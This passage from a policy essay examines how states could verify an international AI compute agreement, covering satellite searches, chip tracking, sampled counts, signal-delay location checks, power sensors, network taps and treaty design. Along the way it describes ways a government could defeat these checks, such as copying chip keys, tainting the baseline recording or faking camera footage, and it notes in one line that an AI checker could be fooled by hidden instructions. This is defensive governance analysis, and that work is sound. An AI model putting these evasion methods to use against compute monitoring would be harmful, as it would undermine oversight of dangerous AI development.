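The 10 MW figure comes from a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program for recognizing data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real cut-off could be well below 10 MW. Four misses are also too few to establish that small sites are undetectable, since a program that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

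Recognizing known data centers in a test is easier than searching a whole country for unknown ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers may be hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings in satellite images, and that AI data centers probably cannot be distinguished from ordinary ones. If a country had 50,000 large industrial buildings and a program wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have 500 false leads to follow. Infrared images might reduce that number, because a data center stays at about the same temperature day and night, though a factory that never shuts down might look similar. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed sites.

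Epoch AI narrows the search by starting with news reports, permits and company documents, then confirms what it finds with satellite images. By November 2026, it had catalogued 96 AI data centers with a combined computing capacity of 15.1 GW. The five largest held about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 3 million in the whole catalog when Koopmanschap and Barten used it. But most of the companies behind these data centers had no reason to hide them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch expects to miss some obscure sites and thinks sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

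### Why power records help less

A data center uses a lot of electricity at all hours, whereas an office building's demand falls at night. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the U.S. government has identified 137 with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A steady load of 10 MW is a reason to look more closely at a site, but it doesn't show what is inside. At 1 MW, the site could equally be a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a load of 0.1 MW is typical of mid-size businesses, of which the United States has millions.

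The investigator also needs meter readings from utilities, which the suspected government may control. A site that generates its own power can stay out of utility records, but if the site is large, satellite images may reveal its generators. TechSpot describes how Epoch's researchers used such images to spot gas turbines that xAI had installed across the state border to power Colossus 2, its data center near Memphis.

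Power records are most useful when combined with images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. Iraq's Tarmiya plant had an oversized electricity supply, but inspectors noticed this clue only after they reached the site.

### Deliberate concealment

These detection limits are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Syria disguised al-Kibar well enough that analysts did not identify it from satellite images alone. A government could similarly put its chips in a steelworks or chemical plant that already has cooling towers and a large power supply.

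Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is actively concealing it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this range as very uncertain because hardly anyone has studied concealment. The upper end exceeds the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents.

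Satellite images may show little of an underground site once construction is over. Sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, but they have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. A careful builder could also dampen the vibrations. Intercepted network traffic would probably reveal even less, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the operator can cut the training network off from the internet.

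### Informants, intelligence and inspections

In the nuclear cases, defectors and exiles gave inspectors some of their best leads. A secret data center would need builders, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Some proposals call for monitoring where AI researchers work, to try to detect when a group of them joins an unexplained project. But smaller sites employ fewer people, so human sources, like satellite evidence, are less likely to expose them.

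Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers' documents could also help reveal a hidden data center, because data centers need many specialized components besides chips.

The methods differ in how much help they need from the government under suspicion.

| Method | What the suspected government has to allow | How it could defeat the method |
|---|---|---|
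| Foreign sales and customs records | Nothing | Buy through front companies or make its own chips |
| Satellite images | Nothing | Hide the cooling or use an existing industrial plant |
| Aircraft and drones | Flights over its territory | Refuse permission |
| Electricity records | Access to utilities' data | Generate its own power or alter the data |
| Foreign intelligence | Nothing, but another government has to share it | Restrict who knows about the site |
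| Whistleblowers | A safe way to report, or to leave the country | Threaten them or their families |
| Interviews | Private conversations with staff | Coach the staff or insist on attending |
| Inspections of undeclared sites | Entry at short notice | Delay entry while it removes the chips |

Methods that need nothing from the suspected government mostly supply only leads. Whistleblowers are a partial exception, because they may bring documents or photographs. Wasil and colleagues recommend international cooperation to protect whistleblowers across borders, which would help those who manage to leave. Interviews inside the country are less promising. In Iraq in early 2003, the IAEA had trouble getting scientists to speak privately and without a recording.

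Foreign intelligence may be the best source of leads on a well-hidden site. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. But an international inspectorate that relied on this intelligence would depend on what the United States chose to pass on. The United States had photographs from inside al-Kibar for about a year before it told the IAEA. The inspectorate would also have little chance of learning about an American site this way.

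Confirming a lead usually requires entering the building. Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite images and open sources with inspections of suspected sites. Inspectors who found a hall full of running AI chips would need little further evidence, but they would have to arrive before the owner moved the chips. A 12-meter container can hold 100 H100s and their cooling, so one truck could remove a small site overnight. At a 10 MW site, the cooling and electrical equipment would take much longer to remove. The owner would have to explain it, but could say that the building had been an ordinary data center.

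Inspectors would also need a right of entry, and governments would have to be willing to invoke it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had a strong form of this right since 1997, but none is publicly known to have used it.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

The argument for tracking chips is that it works at any scale. A missing chip leaves the same gap in the records whether it is in a warehouse with 50,000 others or a container with 99. Tracking would also cover a large project that a government had split among several sites too small for satellites to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking and monitoring known chips should keep working as limits on computing power fall, while searching for hidden sites stops working.

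If inspectors tracked every new chip from the day an agreement began, they would need to search only for older ones. The older chips' share of the total would shrink fairly quickly, because chip production has grown so fast that the last two years' sales make up most of the world's stock. But a hidden stock of 100,000 old chips could do as much work as before, and better algorithms might let it do more.

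Dividing a secret project among many sites also gives investigators more chances to find it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. Suppose a 10,000-chip project occupies ten sites, each with an independent 20 percent chance of discovery. The chance that investigators find at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The 20 percent figure is invented, and the chances would not be fully independent, but each extra site adds staff, suppliers and deliveries that might expose the project.

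Forecasts of how much AI compute a government could hide under a good tracking system vary widely. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed a US–China agreement called Plan A. One of its estimates, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, concerns a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal. The group is 80 percent confident that this effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median of about 0.5 percent and says an American project could probably divert a similar share. Half a percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 100,000, the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range for a hidden site.

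People who have studied the plan disagree about whether that would be enough to matter. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project that used smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But one of the plan's co-authors puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the open ones, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 percent. The risk is higher than one would expect from the covert project's small share of compute, partly because it could copy algorithms from the open ones. All of these estimates are personal judgments about a situation that has not yet arisen.

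Tracking chips looks like the better main method, and searches for buildings could help find chips that predate the agreement or escape tracking. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that whoever runs the tracking system runs it properly, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A government that tracked its own chips could falsify its reports as easily as a registry. Foreign inspectors would need to track the chips from the factory onward, or at least get the sales records directly from companies in other countries.

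## Checking declared chips and their declared uses

For a data center on the registry, inspectors need to check that the listed chips are there and are being used as their owner reports. Inspectors could start counting chips with today's technology, but nobody has yet built a reliable way to check how a rival state uses them.

### Counting a random sample

Inspectors don't have to see every chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they visit data centers and look for a random sample of the chips on the list. If a government has secretly removed a fraction f of the listed chips, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all present is (1 − f)ⁿ. As with tracing a sample of chips from the factory, the chance of finding at least one missing is therefore:

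1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of 100,000 listed chips are gone, 300 random checks give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The chance would be the same for a list of a million chips with 1 percent gone, because it depends on the fraction missing. If the government took only 100 of the 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

These figures assume that inspectors can pick any chip in the country. Suppose 20 data centers hold 5,000 chips each, and the government took all 1,000 missing chips from one of them. If inspectors can visit only three data centers, they have a 15 percent chance of choosing the right one, however many chips they check there.

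Inspectors also have to recognize that a chip is missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers allegedly took the place of the missing servers, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. If half of such dummies fooled the inspectors, the 95 percent chance would fall to 78 percent. Inspectors can reduce this risk by switching a chip on and having it prove its identity with its secret key. They could also name a few chips and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby office.

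Sampling listed chips cannot reveal an unlisted site, however large the sample. In the formula, f is the share of listed chips that are missing. If a government fills a secret data center with chips that were never on the list, f is zero, and so is the chance of detection for any n. The checks would still make it risky to use listed chips there, so the government would need another source, such as smuggling or unreported production.

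### Measuring location by signal delay

Inspectors could also check a chip's location without visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the round trip took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip took 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km from the server, and probably much closer, since real networks are slower than light.

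An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light allows. So a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little. Inspectors could get a tighter estimate by assuming ordinary internet speeds, but an owner with a fast private fiber line could then make a distant chip look close.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this kind of timing on a cloud machine. The measured delays ruled out 9 of 11 false data center locations and were consistent with the true one. Nvidia is developing its own version and reportedly plans to introduce it on its Blackwell chips. The method is fairly cheap, at an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers, but it works only when a chip is running and connected, so inspectors could not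 use it to check chips in a warehouse or in transit.

A government could defeat the method by extracting the key from a chip and copying it to a small computer in the declared data center. The computer would answer promptly and correctly while the chip worked somewhere else, and the timing would show only where the computer is. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's H100s contain such a key, but they doubt that existing chips are secure against the most capable states.

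A government that controlled the measuring servers could also forge the results. Nvidia's version relies on servers that Nvidia runs, which China would be unlikely to accept as a check on American chips. Foreign inspectors would need their own servers.

### Seals and cameras between visits

A count shows only that a chip was there on the day of the visit. To maintain continuity of knowledge until the next visit, inspectors could seal the servers, point cameras at them and monitor what leaves the building. The IAEA keeps its cameras in housings that reveal any tampering, and a data center could use similar ones. Each camera could also be in view of another, which would record anyone who interfered with it.

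Data center staff would have to break the seals fairly often to replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace more than one a day. Inspectors would need someone on hand to reseal the servers, or have to rely on the cameras to monitor these repairs.

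A government might also replace the video with a convincing fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cameras sign their footage with a key stored in their hardware, and that inspectors ask staff on screen to do something unexpected. As with the chips themselves, the signature is only as reliable as the protection of the key.

If a camera fails, inspectors can recover more easily than they could at a uranium plant, because they can recount the chips exactly. But the recount can't show what the chips were used for while the camera was down.

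### Four ways to check use

Inspectors can check how chips are used partly by accounting for their hours. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center log its jobs and that inspectors verify enough of them to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 99 percent of these, 72,000 chip-hours remain unverified. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that is about 10²³ operations, a tenth of the strictest proposed limit on a training run. The site would need to misuse its unverified hours for about ten months to reach the limit. A site with 100,000 chips could reach it in one month, so large sites need more precise checks.

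In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe four technical ways to verify such a log and the work each still needed in 2025.

| Method | What it could reveal | What was still missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the software, model and data each chip used | Well-tested designs that a hostile state could not break, and chipmakers willing to adopt them |
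| Network taps, which copy data passing between machines | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | Suitable taps, and a way to show that the chips ran only that job |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | More computing than the declared jobs require | Suitable sensors, and good estimates of the power each job should use |
| Rerunning a sample of recorded work | Whether the declared job really gives the recorded result | Secure computers that both sides accept, and tests that catch forged records |

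Chip features could in principle give inspectors the most detail, because every other method observes the chip from outside, but they are also the hardest to secure. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Many hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

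External devices avoid that problem because inspectors can add them to existing chips. The exception is the most thorough taps, which would require changes to the hardware that connects the chips. Precise measurements might also require a sensor for every chip, or millions in all. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually make all four methods work, but that violators could probably evade them until research had advanced a long way. They considered whistleblowers and interviews much closer to ready.

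Ansari (2026) was no more optimistic in a later review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. One of these least mature mechanisms is a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips.

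### Tests of power sensors in 2026

Power sensors have made the most visible progress since then. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second power traces. Their program distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

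An operator who wants to hide training will try to make it look like something else. When training was disguised in a way the program had not learned to recognize, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a second test, which looked for the moment when training updates the model, raised detection to at least 98 percent. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from the chip's own software instead of an external probe. They reached 98 percent accuracy, but detection fell to 43 percent against one disguise. A dishonest operator could also falsify software readings, so the external probe seems the better basis for a treaty.

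In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a program that learned only what declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so there was no need to anticipate every way of disguising undeclared work. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

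The reference recording of declared work is the weak point, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's own chip. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program learns to accept training. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed the best-hidden training entirely and raised no extra false alarms, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. A state gains a similar advantage by exaggerating the measurement error in its plutonium account. Inspectors therefore have to control the recording, and then test the alarm with training that is almost as well hidden as the training they hope to catch.

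These results are encouraging but come from single chips. Kimpson used one H200 and a small model, and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector. False alarms could also be a serious problem at scale. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to monitor only a sample of chips, or ignore all but long or repeated alarms.

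Power readings can also put an upper limit on how much computing an operator could have hidden, without identifying the type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive such a limit in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Kimpson reports that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work, because they then know how much power that work needed.

### Recording first and sampling later

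Cankaya's draft design for rival states combines network taps with rerunning. It depends on the operator committing to its records before anyone knows which ones inspectors will examine.

1. A tap copies the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips and computes hashes of it. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the data, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the code or find other data with the same code.
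2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of the jobs it belongs to.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends the data to an isolated room inside its own data center. The room has at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party.
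5. Each set checks that the data matches the hashes, reruns the job and tests whether it followed the rules.
6. If the computers agree, a very short result leaves the room, perhaps only the hashes of any data that broke the rules.

If the inspectors announced their choice first, the operator could prepare honest records for only those jobs. Under this design, any later change to the data would produce a different hash. The sampling formula applies again, with f as the share of false records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.1 percent of the records, however many records there are.

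But the formula treats every record alike, and a large training run may send very little data out of the building. With taps only on the outside connection, an operator could train a forbidden model inside and keep it there. Cankaya and colleagues say that such taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, not to prevent the work directly. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues would monitor training by tapping the much faster internal network or by drawing the monitored boundary around the entire training cluster.

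Rerunning a computation can also give a slightly different result, because AI chips round their calculations and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. The operator would therefore have to record the chip type, the software and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya argues that inspectors could then reproduce the original result exactly.

Even an exact rerun cannot show whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors would need software, possibly another AI model, to assess the content, and someone could try to fool it with instructions hidden in the text.

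The complete system does not yet exist. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of the network device in a few months. Outside experts would have to try to break it before a government could rely on it.

### Whose equipment to trust

A tap supplied by the operator might produce false hashes, and one supplied by the inspectors might copy model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are among a company's most valuable secrets. Either side could hide such a function in a chip, and the other would be unlikely to find it. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

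The design therefore lets each side use its own electronics and gives the other side a copy of the output. The inspectors' tap sends its hashes through an optical fiber, and a splitter gives the operator the same signal. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own data to check whether the message contained anything else. The operator also retransmits the signal to remove information hidden in the timing or the light itself, and the inspectors get a copy back to confirm that the hashes have not changed. The only parts both sides need to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibers, which they can examine under a microscope.

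Inspectors can apply the same caution when they rerun a job to check the result an operator reported. They may need AI chips from a supplier they distrust, since few others are fast enough. Cankaya proposes giving these chips the job's inputs but not the reported result, so that a compromised chip could not simply repeat it. A simpler, trusted computer would then compare the two results.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple design for monitoring devices, take apart a random sample of them, and limit how much information the devices can send. These precautions would add work but seem necessary, because a government that expects inspectors to steal its best models will probably refuse to let them in.

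### Faults, violations and deterrence

An honest operator will sometimes fail a check. At the supercomputing center's replacement rate, a registry of 100,000 chips that was a year out of date would list about 450 chips that staff had already removed. A random check of 300 chips would find one or two missing. If owners had to report replacements within a week, inspectors would rarely find any missing.

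Faults in computing records create the same problem. Suppose 0.1 percent of honest records fail a check because of technical errors. In 3,200 checks, inspectors should expect about three failures, the same number they would expect from an operator who falsified 0.1 percent of its records on faultless equipment. They can tell the two apart only if they already know the normal failure rate. Repeating a check also helps, since a random error in the checking equipment should disappear, but an error in the original job will remain in the record, as a falsified entry would.

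In Cankaya's design, an operator that can't produce data matching its hash has failed outright, but if a rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a false record or a technical problem. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins. The inspectors' equipment could also be rigged to fail so that the failure itself leaks a tiny piece of secret information. Cankaya would therefore limit such faults too.

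Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before anyone calls it a violation. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and partial penalties.

This uncertainty also weakens deterrence. Under Cankaya's condition, cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. When 1 percent of chips are missing, 11 random checks are enough to deter cheating if the loss is more than ten times the gain, and 161 are enough if it is only 1.25 times the gain. Either inspection would be small. But if the loss is less than the gain, no number of checks is enough.

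Repeated inspections favor the inspectors, because a government hiding a violation has to succeed every time. If each monthly inspection had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing the violation, the chance of exposing it within a year would be 93 percent.

A government that can blame a violation on a fault may escape the penalty even after detection. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, but other governments accepted an innocent explanation half the time, the chance of a penalty would be about 48 percent. To deter a violation, the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain. Cankaya's agreed procedure for telling error from malice is meant to prevent this, but the draft leaves its details open because they are partly political.

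## Should AI verification rest on national accounts at all?

Chip counts, power sensors and reruns all start from a list of data centers, and in most proposals the government under inspection writes that list. Researchers disagree about how much verification should depend on it. Their designs differ mainly in where the evidence comes from: national regulators, an international ledger of chips, a rival government's inspectors or its intelligence agencies.

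### Four designs

In the design closest to nuclear safeguards, national regulators report and an international body checks them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that each country's regulator collect notices of the largest training runs and reports on large data centers. An International AI Agency would monitor the regulators, and a country without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an earlier version in 2023, in which an international body would certify jurisdictions instead of companies, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

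The threat of losing chips is strong against a country that imports them. It would hardly affect the United States, whose companies design most of them, and it will weaken against China as Chinese production grows. Belfield also puts trial inspections of data centers last among the agency's five phases, so until then the agency would depend heavily on what the regulators told it.

An international ledger would instead track each chip from the factory. Belfield proposes one as a second layer, with a unique identity for every advanced chip, chain-of-custody records and random audits. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. A foreign manufacturer makes the first entry, so the buyer's government cannot leave the chip out. The ledger is weakest for old chips and chips that a country makes itself.

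Rivals could also monitor each other's data centers directly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, examines how they might do this with special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides have verified. Harack and colleagues think that, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states that made a serious effort could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that adversaries can agree to physical inspections but probably not to trust each other's chips. Direct monitoring would reduce the need to believe a government about what its data centers do, but inspectors would still need to know where all the data centers are.

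Finally, states could rely mainly on their own intelligence. The American–Soviet missile treaties of the 1970s worked roughly this way, with each side using its own satellites and other remote sensors and promising not to interfere with the other's. The closest current proposal is IFP's call for American agencies to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation, though IFP also wants Washington to prepare verification measures with Beijing. Intelligence agencies don't need a declaration to do this, but they have trouble with small sites and can rarely tell what a chip is computing.

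### The case against national accounts

The argument against relying on national accounts has three premises: the government controls the records, it has a motive to falsify them, and outsiders cannot see what it leaves out. If all three are true, honest and dishonest records look the same from abroad, so they are no evidence that the government is complying. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly says that companies' reports on their own AI systems do not replace external oversight. A government that reports on itself is in the same position, but has no regulator above it.

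A government controls its own registry but only some of the records behind it. It can perhaps alter the files of domestic companies, but not a foreign seller's invoices. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the export-controlled nuclear goods. This concentration helps American inspectors check China more than it helps Chinese inspectors check the United States, because most of the key suppliers are American or in places with close ties to Washington. China might reasonably doubt that these suppliers' records are independent.

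A government's motive to cheat depends on what it thinks it would gain. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to halt work toward superintelligence, which they fear would kill everyone, and they call the incentive to cheat illusory. A government that shared their fear would have little reason to run a secret project. But a government might still cheat if it signed mainly to slow its rival or believed the rival was already cheating. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

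The terms of a deal can also strengthen the motive to cheat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If it signed one under pressure, it would have a strong reason to catch up in secret. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports some critics' argument that Beijing has long been dishonest in arms control, and concedes that they may be right. But a country's reputation is weak evidence about a particular registry. South Africa hid a bomb program for years but later declared its uranium accurately. It is safer to design the checks on the assumption that either government might have a motive to cheat.

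The premise about omissions is the weakest. It is close to true for small sites, old chips and chips a country makes itself, but mostly false for a large new data center full of imported chips.

A registry cannot by itself show that its government has no secret project, but inspectors would not necessarily do better without the registry.

### What declarations add

A declaration creates a legal baseline. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any group of connected or co-located chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) has to be in a declared facility. If an inspector found 200 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, that would be a violation, and the inspector wouldn't have to prove what anyone had used them for. The draft also forbids deliberate concealment from other members' satellites, so a false roof like the one at al-Kibar would be a violation too.

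The drafters should have learned from Iran's case to avoid a gap in the baseline. The draft's register lists chips, so a government could apparently build and equip an entire data center without reporting it, as long as no chips had arrived. Iran similarly argued that it did not yet have to report an enrichment plant that contained no uranium. Requiring governments to report large data centers when construction begins would close the gap.

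Declarations also reduce the number of challenge inspections needed. Suppose analysts flag 300 buildings in a country as possible AI data centers, and 270 of them are on its register. Inspectors can visit the 270 under routine rules and keep their challenge inspections for the other 30. Scher and colleagues would allow 20 challenge inspections per country per year, so inspecting those 30 would take 18 months, while inspecting all 300 without a register would take 15 years.

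A national registry is also the best tool against private violators, for the same reason that a state system of accounting for nuclear material is good at catching thieves. Domestic authorities can search buildings, pose as buyers of smuggled chips and compel owners to report. A foreign inspectorate can do little of this, and a government that has banned secret training by companies usually wants to enforce the ban. This is a strong defence of national registries, but it does not address violations by the government itself.

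The state cases support a further reply, which is that later evidence can contradict a specific false statement. Such a statement also gives more people something to report. Scher and colleagues propose protecting anyone who reveals a falsified declaration, voiding their confidentiality contracts and offering them asylum. A technician at a hidden site might not know whether the site was illegal, but would know that the government had lied if it had sworn that it had declared everything.

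### Declarations first, then monitored facilities

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed mixed design. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². National governments would find the chips first, and international monitoring would then take over.

Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would spend up to two years finding the rest. Within 120 days each government would submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

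The draft treaty requires governments to have found every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents by day 120, but under its own schedule they would still be looking for clusters of 16 to 100 long afterwards. Many honest governments would therefore file incomplete registers. A dishonest government could spread 10,000 chips over about 100 such clusters, and anyone who found a few of them might attribute their absence from the register to slow paperwork. It would be easier to hold governments to their registers if each register stated which cluster sizes it covered completely.

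After the count, verification depends much less on the government's word. Owners could keep their chips, but most of the chips would have to be in facilities that inspectors, cameras and sensors monitor continuously. If the inspectorate decided that its methods could not rule out forbidden work at a site, the operator would have to switch the chips off until its methods could. This rule puts the burden of proof on the operator, and no IAEA safeguards agreement contains anything as strong. Training runs between the two thresholds would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

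The draft also blocks several false entries that a government could make in an ordinary registry. Broken or scrapped chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Governments would have to announce transfers 14 days ahead, so moving chips between sites without notice for an inspection would itself be a violation. Inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

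The inspectors would still depend on governments to find old chips. Scher and colleagues admit that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. They reject a scheme based on voluntary submission because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Yet they rate mandatory reporting as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16. That rating makes sense for private owners, but when a government is hiding its own chips, its reports are worth much less than sales records and informants.

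Research is another weak point. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, one chip could do what 27 did before, so to stay equally strict, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 of one. They would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and each country's own agency would enforce the ban. Foreign auditors could work inside some organizations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, but the researcher's own government could supervise the interview. Foreign inspectors learned little from interviewing Iraqi scientists that way in 2003.

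### An inspection the suspect can veto

The draft relies on challenge inspections for sites missing from the register. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, much sooner than the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. But an Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which an accused state cannot do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

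The council would also need consensus to find that a member had broken the agreement. If the United States found good evidence of a secret Chinese data center, or China found good evidence of an American one, the council could neither inspect the site nor record a violation unless the accused country agreed.

Scher and colleagues presumably accept this because neither country would join otherwise. They partly compensate for it by having the inspectorate pass everything it learned to both governments, each of which would also run its own verification using its intelligence agencies. A veto would arouse suspicion, as North Korea's refusal did. Any member with credible evidence could also take "protective actions", which range up to sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort. So when one of the two most important members is the suspect, the agreement relies on intelligence and on members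 acting on their own. A rule that let an inspection go ahead unless both countries opposed it would be much stronger, but harder to negotiate.

The designs therefore leave different things to trust.

| Design | Main evidence | What it still takes on a government's word |
|---|---|---|
| National regulators under an international agency | Regulators' reports and audits | That the regulator also looked for the government's own secret projects |
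| International ledger of chips | Manufacturers' records and audits | The number of old chips, the output of factories inspectors cannot enter, and how owners use their chips |
| Direct monitoring by rivals | Inspectors and devices at data centers | That the list of data centers is complete |
| National intelligence | Satellites, informants and intercepts | Very little, but other countries have to trust whoever holds the intelligence |
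| Scher and colleagues' agreement | All of the above | Small clusters of old chips, secret research, and consent to challenge inspections |

The ledger complements direct monitoring well because it helps inspectors find the chips whose use they need to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a similar combination of technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

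### Secrecy and military sites

Governments may refuse such inspections even if they intend to comply. An article in the defense journal War on the Rocks explains that inspection is hardest to reconcile with secrecy when satellites are not enough and permitted and prohibited work share a site. It cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and visible from outside, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in plants full of unrelated trade secrets. A large data center is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for either permitted or prohibited work.

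Scher and colleagues would therefore allow different rules for sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence data centers, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This is narrower than an exemption, because the inspectorate would still have to confirm that these sites did no dangerous AI work. But like an exemption, it leaves some room for a forbidden project in the buildings where foreigners have the least access.

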